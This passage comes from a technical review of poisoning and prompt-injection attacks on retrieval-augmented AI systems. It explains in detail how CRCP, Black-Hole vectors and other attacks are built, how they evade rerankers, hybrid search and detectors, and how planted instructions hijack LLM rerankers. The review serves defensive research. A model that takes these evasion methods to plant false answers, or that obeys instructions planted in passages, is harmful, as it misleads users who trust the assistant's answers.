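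The comparison adds chunking and reranking together, so their effects can only be roughly separated. CRCP's 92.19% is close to its result with 512-character chunks and about ten points above its result with 128-character chunks, which suggests that the main comparison used the longer chunks. Nie and colleagues report that the older attacks' median retention rates fell by about 0.39 between 512 and 128 characters. If that is an absolute rather than a relative drop, the medians at 512 were around 0.7, which is right at the survival threshold. About half of PoisonedRAG's documents should then have been intact enough to pass, but the attack succeeded on only 13% of questions, so the reranker probably did more than chunking to stop it.

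The success rates also include some answers that were only partly wrong, which mislead users less than fully wrong ones. Nie and colleagues count an answer as accurate if it contains the correct answer, and as a successful attack if it matches the attacker's answer. Under PoisonedRAG, 32.60% of GPT-4o's responses in the simple system were accurate and 88.20% were successful attacks. These add up to 120.8%, so if both measures cover the same questions, at least a fifth of the responses contained both answers.

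### CRCP's four objectives

In CRCP, a language model first drafts a document for the target question and the wrong answer. The attack then replaces tokens step by step, using gradients from open surrogate models in place of the victim's. The attacker has no access to the victim's weights or exact chunking settings. Another version estimates the gradients from the reranker's scores alone.

The search maximises a weighted sum,

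1.0 × retrieval + 2.0 × reranking + 0.5 × coherence − 0.3 × boundary,

in which each term addresses a different way that a planted document can fail.

The retrieval term is the average similarity between the question and the document's chunks over several chunk sizes, because the attacker doesn't know which size the system uses. The reranking term is the score that a surrogate cross-encoder gives each chunk. The boundary term shifts each cut by a random distance and measures how much the chunk's similarity changes. The search subtracts this change, so it favours text whose similarity depends less on where the cuts fall.

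The coherence term is meant to make each chunk complete in itself, but the formula averages the similarity between the question and each word's vector in the chunk. This measures how much of the chunk is about the question, so a passage could score well without forming a connected argument.

Nie and colleagues then ran an ablation on Natural Questions with the full pipeline, removing the terms one at a time to measure what each contributed.

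| Version of CRCP | Attack success with GPT-4o | Change from the full version |
|---|---|---|
| All four terms | 92.2% | |
| Without the boundary term | 61.3% | −30.9 points |
| Without the reranking term | 55.8% | −36.4 points |
| Without the coherence term | 43.4% | −48.8 points |
| Retrieval term only | 14.2% | −78.0 points |

Removing the coherence term causes the largest drop in these figures. In their discussion, however, Nie and colleagues call the reranking term the most important and report drops of 19 points for coherence and 11 for the boundary term, neither of which matches the measured results. The order of the terms is the same for both generators in the ablation, GPT-4o and LLaMA-2-7B.

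A second experiment varied the weights instead of removing the terms, and does support the emphasis on reranking. Averaged over the two generators, success fell from 92.7% to 45.7% when the reranking weight dropped from 2.0 to 0.5. Cutting the coherence weight from 0.5 to 0.1 lowered success only to 80.7%. The two experiments are consistent if CRCP needs the coherence term, which steers text towards the question, but gets most of its benefit from a small weight, while the reranking term needs a large one.

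In the second experiment, Nie and colleagues claim that success stays at or above 91.5% for any reranking weight between 1.0 and 3.0, but they measured 71.6% at 1.0. Their results support the claim only for weights from 2.0 to 3.0, and success drops slightly to 89.6% at 5.0. A weight of 0.5 also did worse than leaving out the reranking term (45.7% against about 56%). A weak signal could conceivably mislead the search more than no signal, but a ten-point difference is large when the reported variation between runs is under 1.2 points.

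The ablation gives limited support for defending against CRCP by keeping the choice of reranker secret or training a custom one. These defences would be more promising if the attack depended mainly on the reranker's score, but it still succeeded on 55.8% of questions without the reranking term. An attacker with no knowledge of the reranker would therefore lose only about two in five of the successes.

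Such an attacker might not have to give up the term. When Nie and colleagues have no suitable surrogate, they substitute a cross-encoder trained on MS MARCO, and they report that attacks transfer well between rerankers of the same type. They cite the ablation as evidence, but it compares terms, not rerankers, so it can't show how well an attack tuned on one reranker works against another.

### Chunk size, late chunking and existing defences

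Smaller chunks weakened CRCP but didn't stop it. Nie and colleagues tested it with three retrievers, two rerankers (MonoT5 and BGE-Reranker-Base) and two chunking methods. In early chunking, the usual method, the system cuts the document first and embeds each chunk separately. In late chunking, the system runs the whole document through the embedding model and then divides the resulting word vectors into chunks, so each chunk's vector reflects the text around it. The results are averages over the six retriever-reranker combinations, for Natural Questions with GPT-4o.

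| Chunk size | Early chunking | Late chunking |
|---|---|---|
| 128 characters | 82.3% | 72.1% |
| 256 characters | 86.5% | 81.8% |
| 512 characters | 92.0% | 89.7% |

Late chunking mixes the planted sentences with their surroundings, which weakens their match to the question. The effect is about ten points for the smallest chunks and nearly disappears for the largest, which already contain plenty of context. Late chunking changes only the retriever's vectors, since the cross-encoder scores the chunk's text, which is the same under both methods.

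The best and worst settings in the table differ by twenty points, but getting most of that reduction would lower answer quality. Twenty-word chunks also break up legitimate documents, for example by separating the holiday rule from its exception. An operator who already uses late chunking to improve retrieval gets a small security benefit, but the results are a poor reason to adopt very short chunks.

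Nie and colleagues also tested four defences that act after retrieval. Without them, CRCP's success rate against GPT-4o on Natural Questions was 92.2%. InstructRAG, which trains the generator to explain which passages it relied on, lowered it to 84.1%. SeCon-RAG, which filters passages by meaning and then checks them for conflicts, lowered it to 78.4%. AstuteRAG, which combines the passages with information the model learned in training, lowered it to 73.1%, and TrustRAG, which clusters documents to find suspicious groups, lowered it to 69.0%. Across all the models and datasets, the success rate never fell below 65%.

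InstructRAG was the weakest defence in all twelve combinations of model and dataset, although the discussion of these results describes it as partially effective and says that AstuteRAG and TrustRAG "fail". None of the four defences came close to stopping the attack, but TrustRAG reduced its success by about a quarter in the GPT-4o test, which is worth having if it adds little overhead.

Nie and colleagues say TrustRAG and AstuteRAG are weak against CRCP because the attack needs only one good passage at the top of the ranking. This is puzzling, because they describe both defences as consistency votes across documents, which should work well against a single false passage. A likelier explanation is that CRCP builds a document as a series of passages that each make the false claim independently, so one planted document can supply several chunks that agree with each other. Counting all chunks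 from the same source as one vote would remove that advantage, although an attacker who could plant several documents would regain it.

### Support from other studies

The CRCP study's results and discussion disagree in many places, so its exact percentages deserve less trust than its general finding. Other work supports that finding but suggests that the size of the collapse varies widely.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, a paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), also finds that a reranker can greatly reduce the effect of earlier poisoning attacks, but that an attack designed with the reranker in mind can get past it. The paper's attack makes very small changes to a misleading document so that the document passes reranking and remains readable. It did better than existing attacks across several datasets, language models and rerankers, and it could remain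 dangerous with only one planted document.

In *SilentRetrieval* (2026), a cross-encoder reranker only cut the share of questions with planted text in the top ten from 84.6% to 73.2%, whereas the older attacks in the CRCP study lost most of their success. How much protection a reranker gives therefore depends heavily on how the attacker writes the text.

Hu and colleagues independently found that existing attacks lose much of their effect once the system processes documents normally, including chunking them. They also found that many attacks are designed for the exact wording the attacker expects the user to type, and that slight rephrasing could halve their success. CRCP addresses this by optimising over several versions of each question.

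For their own attack, Confundo, Hu and colleagues fine-tune a language model to write planted passages, rewarding it when a passage ranks well with surrogate retrievers, misleads a surrogate generator, remains effective under rephrasing and chunking, and reads naturally. The attacker has no access to the target system and can't send it questions. Under realistic conditions, Confundo was up to 1.68 times as effective at planting wrong answers as attacks designed for that purpose, while CRCP beat PoisonedRAG by a factor of seven in the full pipeline. The reranker may explain part of the difference between these results, since Hu and colleagues concentrate on document processing and question wording, but the two studies also use different attacks and test conditions.

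### Detectors that use the models' internal signals

Defenders have responded by examining the internal computations of ranking models. A planted passage may get the same score as a legitimate one, but the model may compute that score differently, and operators can measure the difference because they run the model themselves.

*ProGRank* (Yin, Qi and Cheng, 2026) tests how stable a passage's match with the question is. It hides random words in the passage and randomly switches off parts of the retriever, repeating this 20 times and recording a gradient each time. The gradient shows how the similarity score would respond to small changes in a few of the retriever's parameters. If an attacker has tuned a handful of tokens to produce the match, hiding them should change the gradient sharply. A legitimate passage usually matches through many words, so its gradients should stay similar.

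ProGRank measures agreement by dividing the length of the average gradient by the root mean square of the individual lengths. If all the gradients are equal, the ratio is 1. If they all have the same length but half point at right angles to the other half, it is about 0.71. The penalty is the negative logarithm of this ratio, so it is zero for perfect agreement and about 0.35 in the second case. Another penalty depends on the least stable tenth of the 20 runs, so a passage that is usually stable but sometimes changes a lot still loses points. ProGRank subtracts both penalties from the similarity score and reorders the candidates.

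The penalties are large compared with the retriever's cosine similarity scores, which never exceed 1. With the settings used in the experiments, a passage loses roughly 0.9 if its least stable runs differ from the average gradient by a quarter of that gradient's length. Stability can therefore affect the final order more than relevance does, which may explain why ProGRank sometimes hurts ordinary performance. Without an attack, F1 (the overlap between the system's answer and the correct one) fell from 0.440 to 0.304 on HotpotQA, although results on Natural Questions rose slightly.

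Yin, Qi and Cheng tested ProGRank against three attacks, the gradient-based version of PoisonedRAG, Joint-GCG and LIAR, which is also an optimisation attack. They also tested it against attacks designed to evade it, and many proposed defences are not tested this way. An attack counted as successful only if the answer contained the attacker's claim and not the correct one, a stricter rule than the CRCP study used. The figures are averages over the three attacks.

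| Dataset | No defence | ProGRank | ProGRank, attacks built to evade it |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 88.2% | 1.1% | 3.0% |
| Natural Questions | 67.8% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| MS MARCO | 79.9% | 3.3% | 4.9% |

The evasive attacks did slightly better than the ordinary ones, but no average success rate reached 5%. The samples may be very small, though. Several of ProGRank's accuracy figures are 0.400 with a standard deviation of 0.516, which matches yes-or-no scoring on ten questions, whereas the competing defences' figures on the same data fit a sample of about 100. If the near-zero attack success rates against ProGRank also come from ten questions, they are weak evidence, because an attack with a true success rate of 25% would fail on all ten about one time in 18.

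The candidate pools were small too, with 50 clean passages per question. The undefended system had no cross-encoder, so some of the improvement might duplicate what an ordinary reranker already does. ProGRank is also slow, taking an average of 4.7 seconds per question when a production system might allow only about 200 milliseconds for all of retrieval. Yin, Qi and Cheng suggest applying the test only to the highest-scoring candidates, which would reduce the delay.

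All three attacks tune tokens to raise particular scores, and ProGRank works best when a few tokens account for most of the match. Yin, Qi and Cheng don't claim that every poisoned passage is unstable. A fluent false passage written by a language model without tuning might look as stable as a legitimate one. CRCP falls somewhere between these cases. It also uses gradients to replace tokens, but its boundary and coherence terms reward text whose relevance is spread through the chunk. Nobody appears to have tested ProGRank against CRCP.

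*Defending RAG Against Knowledge Poisoning Using Cross-Encoder Activation Signals* (Moradi, Noughabi and colleagues, 2026) describes CEG-RAG, a system that uses the reranker to detect poisoned chunks. It reads the activations inside a cross-encoder, which are the intermediate numbers computed on the way to a relevance score. A classifier trained on these activations estimates whether the retrieved set contains a poisoned chunk and, if so, which one. The system then replaces the suspicious chunks with others, so the generator still receives the same amount of text. The reranker has to process the candidates anyway, so much of the computation is already done.

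On the same three datasets, CEG-RAG detected more than 85% of poisoned sets and located more than 88.4% of poisoned chunks, with very few false alarms. It lowered the attack success rate by an average of 88.74%. If that reduction is relative, an attack that had worked 90% of the time would still work about 10% of the time.

In their abstract, Moradi and colleagues report that the detector is robust across different reranker configurations, but they mention no attack designed to evade it. CRCP's attacker already computes gradients through a surrogate cross-encoder to raise a poisoned passage's score, and could add a term to the objective that moves the activations towards those of benign passages. That would be harder if the operator had fine-tuned its reranker privately, because the surrogate's activations would no longer match the real ones, but how much harder is unclear without a test.

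## Hybrid search and corpus filters against attackers who adapt

Teams usually adopt hybrid search to get better results, but it may also make retrieval harder to fool because it scores each passage by keywords as well as by embeddings. In 2026, researchers measured how much protection it adds, and some repeated the test with an attacker who knew about the defence.

### How a system combines two scores

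BM25 scores, unlike cosine similarities, have no upper limit, so adding the two would usually let the keyword score decide the order. Thornton (2026), in *Semantic Chameleon*, rescales both scores to run from 0 to 1 for each question and then takes a weighted average:

score = α × embedding score + (1 − α) × keyword score.

With α at 0.7, a passage with the best embedding score and the worst keyword score gets 0.70. A passage with 0.8 for embeddings and 0.6 for keywords gets 0.56 + 0.18 = 0.74 and ranks higher.

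Sung, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning*, merge the embedding and keyword lists with reciprocal rank fusion, which uses passages' ranks and ignores their scores. For each list in which a passage appears, the system adds 1 ÷ (60 + its rank) to the passage's total. A passage that ranks first by embeddings but is missing from the keyword list gets 1/61, or about 0.016. One that ranks fiftieth in both lists gets 2/110, or about 0.018, and so ranks higher.

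Both methods therefore favour passages that do fairly well in both keyword and vector search. A gradient-based attack chooses tokens that bring a text's vector close to the question's, but these need not be words from the question, so the text can score poorly on BM25 and drop out of the merged list. Conversely, a page that repeats "unused holiday" many times may do well on keywords, but its vector may be too far from the question's if the rest of the page is about something else.

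### An attack tuned for embeddings, then for both

Thornton's attack plants two documents. One is mostly ordinary text that links a harmless topic to the attacker's topic, and the other contains the harmful instructions. The attacker can add documents and knows the embedding model or a similar one. In the main test, Thornton ran 50 attacks on 67,941 posts from Security Stack Exchange, a question-and-answer site, and counted how often both documents appeared in the top five results. A stricter measure also required the documents to stay dormant, meaning they came up for fewer than 30% of harmless questions.

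| Search method | What the attacker tuned for | Attacks | Both documents retrieved | Both retrieved, and dormant otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings only | Embeddings | 50 | 38% | 6% |
| Hybrid, α = 0.3, 0.5 or 0.7 | Embeddings | 50 | 0% | 0% |
| Hybrid, α = 0.7 | Both | 25 | 100% | 20% |
| Hybrid, α = 0.5 | Both | 25 | 100% | 36% |
| Hybrid, α = 0.3 | Both | 25 | 100% | 44% |

Hybrid search stopped all 50 attacks that weren't designed for it, at each of the three weights. The attacker who tuned the text for both scores got both documents retrieved every time. Thornton concludes that hybrid search still makes attacks harder, with success going from 38% to 20–44%, but those figures come from different measures. On either measure alone, the informed attacker did better against hybrid search than the uninformed attacker did against embeddings alone.

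The results show that the 0% depends on the attacker not expecting a keyword score. They don't show that hybrid search helps attackers, because Thornton did not run the joint attack against embeddings alone, which would be the fair comparison. Thornton also ran it on a sample of only 2,000 posts, where fewer legitimate passages compete for the top places.

The stricter measure also matters less to some attackers. Someone who wants the assistant to give a wrong answer about holiday carry-over may not care whether the planted page also comes up for questions about sick pay, although a page that appears often is easier to notice. For an attacker who doesn't care, the relevant success rate in this test is 100%.

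Thornton recommends an embedding weight of 0.5 or less. However, the three weights did equally well against the uninformed attacker, and the informed attacker did worst at 0.7, because lower embedding weights reward planted keywords more. The evidence for any particular weight is weak, because the gap between 20% and 44% is only six attacks out of 25 and Thornton did not measure how the weights affect ordinary search quality.

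The collection made a large difference. On a sample of 2,000 Wikipedia articles, all 25 attacks that Thornton tuned for embeddings got both planted documents retrieved, with or without hybrid search. They failed only the dormancy test, because those documents came up for over 90% of harmless questions. Thornton attributes this to vocabulary. Few Wikipedia articles discuss computer security, so planted text about it stands out, whereas the security site has many genuine posts that use the same words. Hybrid search may therefore protect a company's assistant better on topics that many documents cover than on a rule that appears on one page.

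Thornton also tested the generator by putting both documents directly into its prompt alongside five harmless ones. Across five models and 15 scenarios, the attack's success rate ranged from 46.7% with GPT-5.3 to 93.3% with Llama 4. Since even the most resistant model often followed the planted text, defenders can gain a lot at the retrieval stage.

### Text that repeats the question

An attacker can target the keyword score without optimisation by copying the question into the planted text. Sung and colleagues tested this on two small scientific collections, SciFact (5,183 documents) and NFCorpus (3,633). Their hybrid search merges BM25 with latent semantic analysis, an older way of turning texts into vectors. A single planted document containing the full question and some unrelated text reached the top ten for every SciFact question and 88.9% of NFCorpus questions. With five documents per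 question, the NFCorpus figure was 91.0%. A modern embedding model used alone did no better, as copies of the question reached its top ten for every question in both collections.

Thornton had also tried adding keywords to the planted documents, in 25 combinations of keyword density and hybrid weight, and none succeeded. This is compatible with Sung and colleagues' result because the tests differ. Thornton's keywords made up at most 15% of a document, and the attack needed both documents in the results. Sung and colleagues used the whole question and needed only one document in the top ten.

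Attackers rarely know the exact wording of a question, so Sung and colleagues also tested planted documents that included only a few of the question's words. They used 162 SciFact questions with at least eight significant words. When each planted document included two random words from the question, about a fifth of it, a planted document reached the top ten for 39.5% of questions. With four words, the figure was 89.5%. An attacker who can guess a few of the words an employee would use to ask about holiday has a good chance of getting past this kind of hybrid search.

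### Reranking on top of hybrid search

The attack in *SilentRetrieval* also gets past hybrid search easily. The attacker has white-box access to the retriever and starts from the genuine passage it ranks first for the question. The attack replaces several words at a time while keeping the text fluent, and a language model then adds a sentence with the false claim. The test used 3,452 questions and 361,000 passages, with one planted passage per question. GPT-4 judged whether the final answer endorsed the claim.

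| Defence | Planted text in top ten | Planted text in top five | Attack success | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.6% | 76.8% | 57.5% | |
| Hybrid search | 79.2% | 68.1% | 52.3% | |
| Small reranker | 73.2% | 62.4% | 46.8% | 120 ms |
| Hybrid search and small reranker | 67.3% | 54.7% | 41.5% | 120 ms from the reranker |

Hybrid search alone lowered the top-ten rate by only 5.4 points, although it had stopped all of Thornton's uninformed attacks. The starting passage may explain much of the difference. The best genuine match for a question probably already shares many of its words, so the attacker gets a good keyword score without trying.

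The generator read five passages. In all four rows, when the planted text was among them, the attack succeeded on 75% to 77% of the questions. Hybrid search and reranking therefore helped by keeping the planted text out of the prompt. When they failed to, the generator was about as likely to repeat the false claim as with no defence.

Larger rerankers did somewhat better than the small one, MiniLM-L6-v2, which has 22 million parameters. A 33-million-parameter version lowered the top-ten rate by 4.3 points to 68.9% and added 180 milliseconds. MonoT5-base, with 220 million parameters, lowered it to 68.4%, only half a point further, and added 340 milliseconds. Combining the small reranker with hybrid search gave a lower rate than either larger reranker alone, so a team that has only embedding search would probably gain more by adding keyword search than by switching to a larger reranker.

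The adaptive attack adds a reranker score to its objective, computed with a cross-encoder from the defender's model family. Against the small reranker, this raised the top-ten rate from 73.2% to 79.4%, recovering a little over half of the drop the reranker had caused. Against hybrid search and the reranker together, the attack also rewarded overlap with the question's words, but the top-ten rate rose only from 67.3% to 71.6%, recovering a quarter of the drop. Attack success rates rose to 51.2% against the reranker alone and 44.1% against the combined defence.

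Optimising one document took 15 minutes in the ordinary attack, 42 minutes with the reranker's score added, and 51 minutes with the keyword term as well. The extra time matters to someone who wants to poison thousands of questions, but much less to someone who cares about a single question. The adaptive attack ran only against the smallest reranker, so the advantage of the larger ones has been shown only against attackers who ignore them. CRCP, the attack built to survive chunking and reranking, lost almost none of its effectiveness in its full pipeline, so attackers can achieve more than a partial recovery.

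Passage isolation, a defence at the generator, reduced the attack's success rate further. The model answers the question separately from each retrieved passage, and the system takes the majority answer. With one planted passage out of five, the attack still succeeded on 38.2% of questions, probably because many genuine passages don't contain an answer, leaving fewer answers to outvote the planted one. With ten passages, the rate fell to 31.4%. Combining isolation over five passages with hybrid search and reranking brought it to 25.6%, at six times the normal latency.

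### Filters that look for suspicious vectors

Hybrid search and reranking judge a passage against a question, whereas a corpus filter can examine the stored vectors for signs that an attacker planted them, before any question arrives. In *Can You Trust the Vectors in Your Vector Database?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested such filters against an attack that places vectors close to as many questions as possible.

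The Black-Hole attack relies on a property of high-dimensional spaces. If the stored vectors are independent draws from a distribution with total variance m, the squared distance between two of them is 2m on average, while the squared distance from one of them to the centre of the collection is only about m. The centre is therefore closer by a factor of about 1.4. With few dimensions, some pairs of vectors still lie close together by chance, but with hundreds of dimensions nearly all distances stay near their averages. In simulations, the centre was almost never a vector's nearest neighbour with 10 dimensions, but it could be the nearest neighbour of every vector with 1,000.

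Genuine documents rarely lie at the centre of a collection's vectors, so a malicious vector placed there has little competition. But real collections cover many topics, and vectors at a single centre took only about 30% of the top-ten places. Li and colleagues therefore divided the collection into more than 3,000 clusters and placed vectors at the centre of each. On HotpotQA, malicious vectors equal to 1% of the collection took 77% of the top-ten places.

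One percent is a lot of vectors, about 88,000 for MS MARCO's 8.8 million passages. At 0.1%, the attack took 41% of the places on HotpotQA and 15% on MS MARCO. The attacker must also be able to write vectors, not only text. An employee who uploads a page can't choose its vector, because the embedding model computes it. The attack is more plausible where a company downloads a public dataset with the vectors included. In three such datasets, poisoned copies took more than 71% of the top-ten places.

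Si, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SeCon-RAG*, propose a filter that seems well suited to this attack. It divides the collection into clusters and flags documents that lie too close to a cluster's centre, because texts that an attacker generates for the same question tend to resemble one another. (Read literally, their formula removes the documents far from the centre, but their explanation and the Black-Hole test both concern the close ones.)

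On HotpotQA with 10,000 clusters, the filter flagged 98.3% of the malicious vectors from an attacker with full access to the database. That attacker had computed cluster centres from the same stored vectors as the filter, so the malicious vectors lay almost exactly at the centres the filter checked. The filter flagged only 13.5% of those from an attacker who had never seen the stored vectors. This attacker had instead collected questions from public datasets, embedded them with the same model, clustered the results and used the cluster centres.

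Questions and documents tend to occupy different regions of the embedding space, since questions are short and have similar forms. The centres of question clusters are therefore away from the centres of document clusters, and the filter finds nothing unusual around them. Users' questions fall in the same region, so they still retrieve the malicious vectors. The attacker with substitute data took 93% of the top-ten places on HotpotQA, more than the attacker with full access. This attack worked well on ten of 14 datasets. On the other four, the questions were so similar to the documents that the attacker gained little.

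The test covered only the cluster check, which is half of SeCon-RAG's first stage. That stage removes a document only if a language model also flags it, after comparing the people, things and relationships in the document with those in a few verified documents. The first stage therefore can't remove more than the 13.5% that the cluster check flagged here. SeCon-RAG's later check for conflicts might catch some of the rest.

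*TrustRAG* (Zhou, Lee and colleagues, 2025) clusters the retrieved passages into two groups and removes a tightly packed group that looks planted, unless its texts share too few words. Li and colleagues ran the clustering step on the top ten results, where it flagged 73.7% of the malicious vectors from the full-access attacker and 58.3% of those from the other attacker. But the attack had already filled most of the list. If 9.3 of the ten passages are malicious and the filter removes 58.3% of them, nearly four remain, alongside at most one genuine passage. The filter also leaves the malicious vectors in the database, where later questions can retrieve them.

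The clustering step helps little when an attacker plants a single text. In Zhou and colleagues' own tests on HotpotQA, with one PoisonedRAG document per question and a 12-billion-parameter Mistral model, the attack succeeded 68% of the time without a defence, 54% with clustering, and 13% with a second stage added. In that stage, the model writes down relevant information from its training and checks the passages against it. This works for general knowledge, but a model has no independent knowledge of facts specific to one company, such as how many days' holiday its staff can carry over.

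### Detectors that count retrievals

Li and colleagues designed a detector that takes a small sample of stored vectors, searches for the nearest neighbours of each and removes vectors that come up unusually often. Against the full-access attacker, it cut the malicious share of the top-ten places from 77.0% to 7.1% on HotpotQA and from 54.9% to 1.5% on MS MARCO. Ordinary search still found about 95% of the correct neighbours. Against the attacker with substitute data, the HotpotQA share fell only from 93.4% to 91.9%.

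The detector fails for the same reason as the cluster filter. Its sample comes from the documents, but the malicious vectors lie near the questions. An operator who logs past questions could sample from those instead, which would put the sample in the region the attacker targets. Li and colleagues did not test this.

Thornton tested a related detector, which compares how often a document is retrieved for sensitive questions and for harmless ones. With a threshold that raised one false alarm per 10,000 retrievals, it caught 66.7% of planted documents in the Wikipedia collection but only 16.7% in the security collection. Planted documents are harder to distinguish in a collection where genuine documents are also retrieved for sensitive questions.

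Another option is to change the embedding space so that no vector can be close to everything, but this makes search less accurate. Li and colleagues tried three methods. The best compromise, CL2, lowered the malicious share to between 1.7% and 12.3% but found only 59% to 77% of the correct neighbours. Another method found 86% to 90% of them but barely weakened the attack.

### What an admission check costs

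A defender can guard against passages that copy the question by rejecting those that match it suspiciously well. Sung and colleagues tested this kind of check on the top 50 candidates. It computes the share of the question's words that each passage contains, giving rare words more weight, and rejects passages whose share is above a threshold.

At a threshold of 0.95, the check removed every planted document that contained the full question. It also removed genuine documents, so Sung and colleagues ran it on clean collections to measure the loss. On SciFact, ranking quality (nDCG@10, from 0 to 1) fell only from 0.465 to 0.440. On NFCorpus it fell by half, from 0.267 to 0.134, and up to 4% of questions had fewer than ten candidates left.

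The difference probably comes from question length. NFCorpus questions average about 2.5 significant words, so an ordinary document on the topic is likely to contain all of them and look like a copy. Employees also type short questions into workplace assistants, where a check like this would remove many of the best answers.

A lower threshold catches attackers who use only some of the question's words, but it reduces ranking quality far more, and no threshold worked well on both collections. With four words per planted document, the 0.95 threshold still let planted text into the top ten for 78.0% of SciFact questions and 22.3% of NFCorpus questions. A threshold of 0.40 cut these figures to 5.3% and 0.3%, but ranking quality without an attack fell to 0.082 and 0.065, a loss of about 80%.

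The overlap check should be fast because it only counts shared words in 50 passages, whereas the rerankers added 120 to 340 milliseconds. Sung and colleagues also tried maximal marginal relevance, a method that reorders candidates to avoid near-duplicates. It added about 1.5 milliseconds but didn't reduce the share of questions with planted text in the top ten.

### Which barriers faced an informed attacker

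Researchers have tested few of these barriers against text designed to get past them. Thornton ran such a test for hybrid search, and *SilentRetrieval* includes one for the smallest reranker, with and without hybrid search. Its attack also keeps perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is to a language model, below a limit that a defender might use in a filter. A separately built filter with the same limit caught 8.7% of *SilentRetrieval*'s passages, compared with 78.6% of PoisonedRAG's.

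The larger rerankers and passage isolation were tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade them. The overlap check is an intermediate case. The four-word documents often evaded it, but Sung and colleagues wrote them to vary how much the attacker knew about the question, not to defeat the check.

Neither attacker in the Black-Hole study tried to avoid the cluster filters or the retrieval-count detector. The one with substitute data still evaded most of them, so an attacker who tried would probably be detected even less often. Even the 98.3% detection rate may not last, because an attacker with full access could move each vector slightly away from its cluster's centre until it no longer crossed the filter's threshold. The vectors would then be retrieved for fewer questions, but Li and colleagues did not measure how many fewer.

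## LLM rerankers that obey instructions inside documents

Most of the attacks above raise a passage's score by making it resemble the question or a good answer. If the reranker is a language model that takes its task from a prompt, an attacker can also add an instruction to the passage telling the model to rank it first. The product-search test included a fixed instruction of this kind, which usually worked on the reranker when retrieval was frozen.

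### Ranking four passages

Suppose the retriever returns four passages for the employee's question about unused holiday. Passage A gives the five-day rule, B discusses holidays without answering the question, and C covers sick pay. D is a planted page that claims staff may carry over twenty days and contains an instruction to rank it first.

A language model can order these passages in several ways, which *How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) compares across 22 reranking methods. In pairwise ranking, the model reads the question and two passages and names the more relevant one. Four passages make six pairs, and the system can rank the passages by how many comparisons each one wins. A hundred passages make 4,950 pairs, so practical systems use a sorting algorithm that skips most of the comparisons.

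In setwise ranking, the model reads a small set of passages, here all four, and picks the best one. For longer lists, the system can arrange the passages in a tree and move the winner of each set up a level until the best reaches the top. In listwise ranking, the model reads all four and writes out their full order, such as A, B, D, C. If the list is too long for one prompt, the system ranks overlapping windows from the bottom up and carries the best passages into the next window.

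Under all three schemes, the prompt contains D's text while the model judges another passage, so D's text can affect that judgment. The prompt format does little to separate text to be judged from instructions to follow. The listwise reranker in the product-search study, for example, receives each passage in a user message, just as it receives the request to rank. If D's instruction works, the model prefers D to A in the pairwise comparison, picks D from the set or puts D at the top of the list, and A loses its place even though its text is unchanged.

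Passage order can also change the result without any planted text. *Ranked by Position* (2026) assumes an attacker who supplies the candidate list and can try different orders. In a test on film recommendations, trying 50 orders brought 12% of the chosen targets into the top five, but it brought none there when the reranker's output didn't depend on order.

### Scoring each passage separately

With a cross-encoder, D's text can change only D's score. The cross-encoder also has no task instructions for D to override, because its training fixed the task.

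D can still win by scoring higher than A. In *Analyzing Adversarial Attacks on Sequence-to-Sequence Relevance Models*, Parry and colleagues (2024) attacked monoT5, which scores each passage separately inside a short fixed template. Repeating the template's words in a passage raised its average rank for every size of monoT5 except the largest. *Illusions of Relevance* (2025) reports that inserting the query's words into an irrelevant passage can move it to the top of the results for both retrievers and rerankers.

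In *GEO-Bench*, Nimase, Chen and colleagues (2026) scored the same edited listings with four LLM rankers and one cross-encoder. The garbled strings from SRP, a gradient-based attack, raised a listing by about 0.3 places in a list of ten with Llama 3.1 8B and by about one place with the cross-encoder. Adding quotations raised the listing by about 0.9 places with Llama but lowered it by about the same amount with the cross-encoder. Cross-encoders therefore have their own weaknesses, but text tuned to attack one kind of reranker may fail on the other.

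### The Ranking Blind Spot

*The Ranking Blind Spot* (Qian, Zeng and colleagues, September 2025) tests two kinds of planted instruction. Decision objective hijacking tells the model to stop judging relevance and do a simpler task that the planted passage always wins. Decision criteria hijacking keeps the ranking task but redefines relevance so that the planted passage counts as the most relevant, whatever it contains. Replacing the task requires some knowledge of the ranking scheme, because the planted text has to ask for an answer in the right format, whereas redefining relevance works under any scheme.

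The experiments used TREC Deep Learning 2019 and 2020, two web-search test collections in which people have graded passages for relevance. Each trial used a pair or set of four passages with different grades, and each test had about 4,096 trials. The attack went into a passage that would normally lose, and it succeeded if the model chose that passage or ranked it first. These are the success rates for the 2019 collection.

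| Model | Pairwise, task | Pairwise, criterion | Setwise, task | Setwise, criterion | Listwise, task | Listwise, criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 91.4% | 26.8% | 71.6% | 61.7% | 20.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 99.4% | 95.1% | 92.1% | 96.7% | 52.0% | 97.6% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 99.6% | 71.0% | 97.7% | 91.4% | 94.9% | 97.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 100.0% | 100.0% | 97.2% | 99.9% | 78.9% | 99.9% |
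| GPT-4.1 mini | 98.0% | 100.0% | 98.3% | 100.0% | 59.3% | 99.9% |

The rates exclude trials in which the model gave no valid answer. This left fewer than 300 trials for Gemma 3 27B under listwise ranking, but the later replication had about 4,000 and found similar rates.

Qian and colleagues concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable, perhaps because they follow instructions better. But in their own test on real web pages, the larger of two models was less vulnerable. For ten search queries, they took Google's top ten pages, added the criterion text to the page the model had ranked last, and had Llama 3 rank the pages in pairs under 11 prompts. The page rose by an average of 3.5 places with the 8-billion-parameter model and 1.5 with the 70-billion one. Both shifts may have been modest because whole web pages are much longer than the test passages, but that doesn't explain why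 the larger model was less affected.

### The 2026 replication

In February 2026, *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang and colleagues) repeated and extended the experiments. Its pairwise and setwise results differed from the originals by less than six percentage points on average. The largest gaps were in listwise ranking with the replaced task, where an error in the original attack text led to invalid answers. With the error corrected, Llama 3.3's rate was 54.6% instead of 78.9%.

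Pairwise and setwise ranking were the most vulnerable overall. Listwise ranking was more resistant on average, but it had little advantage with the larger models. Under the redefined criterion, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B, Gemma 3 27B, Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini all ranked the planted passage first in at least 97% of listwise trials.

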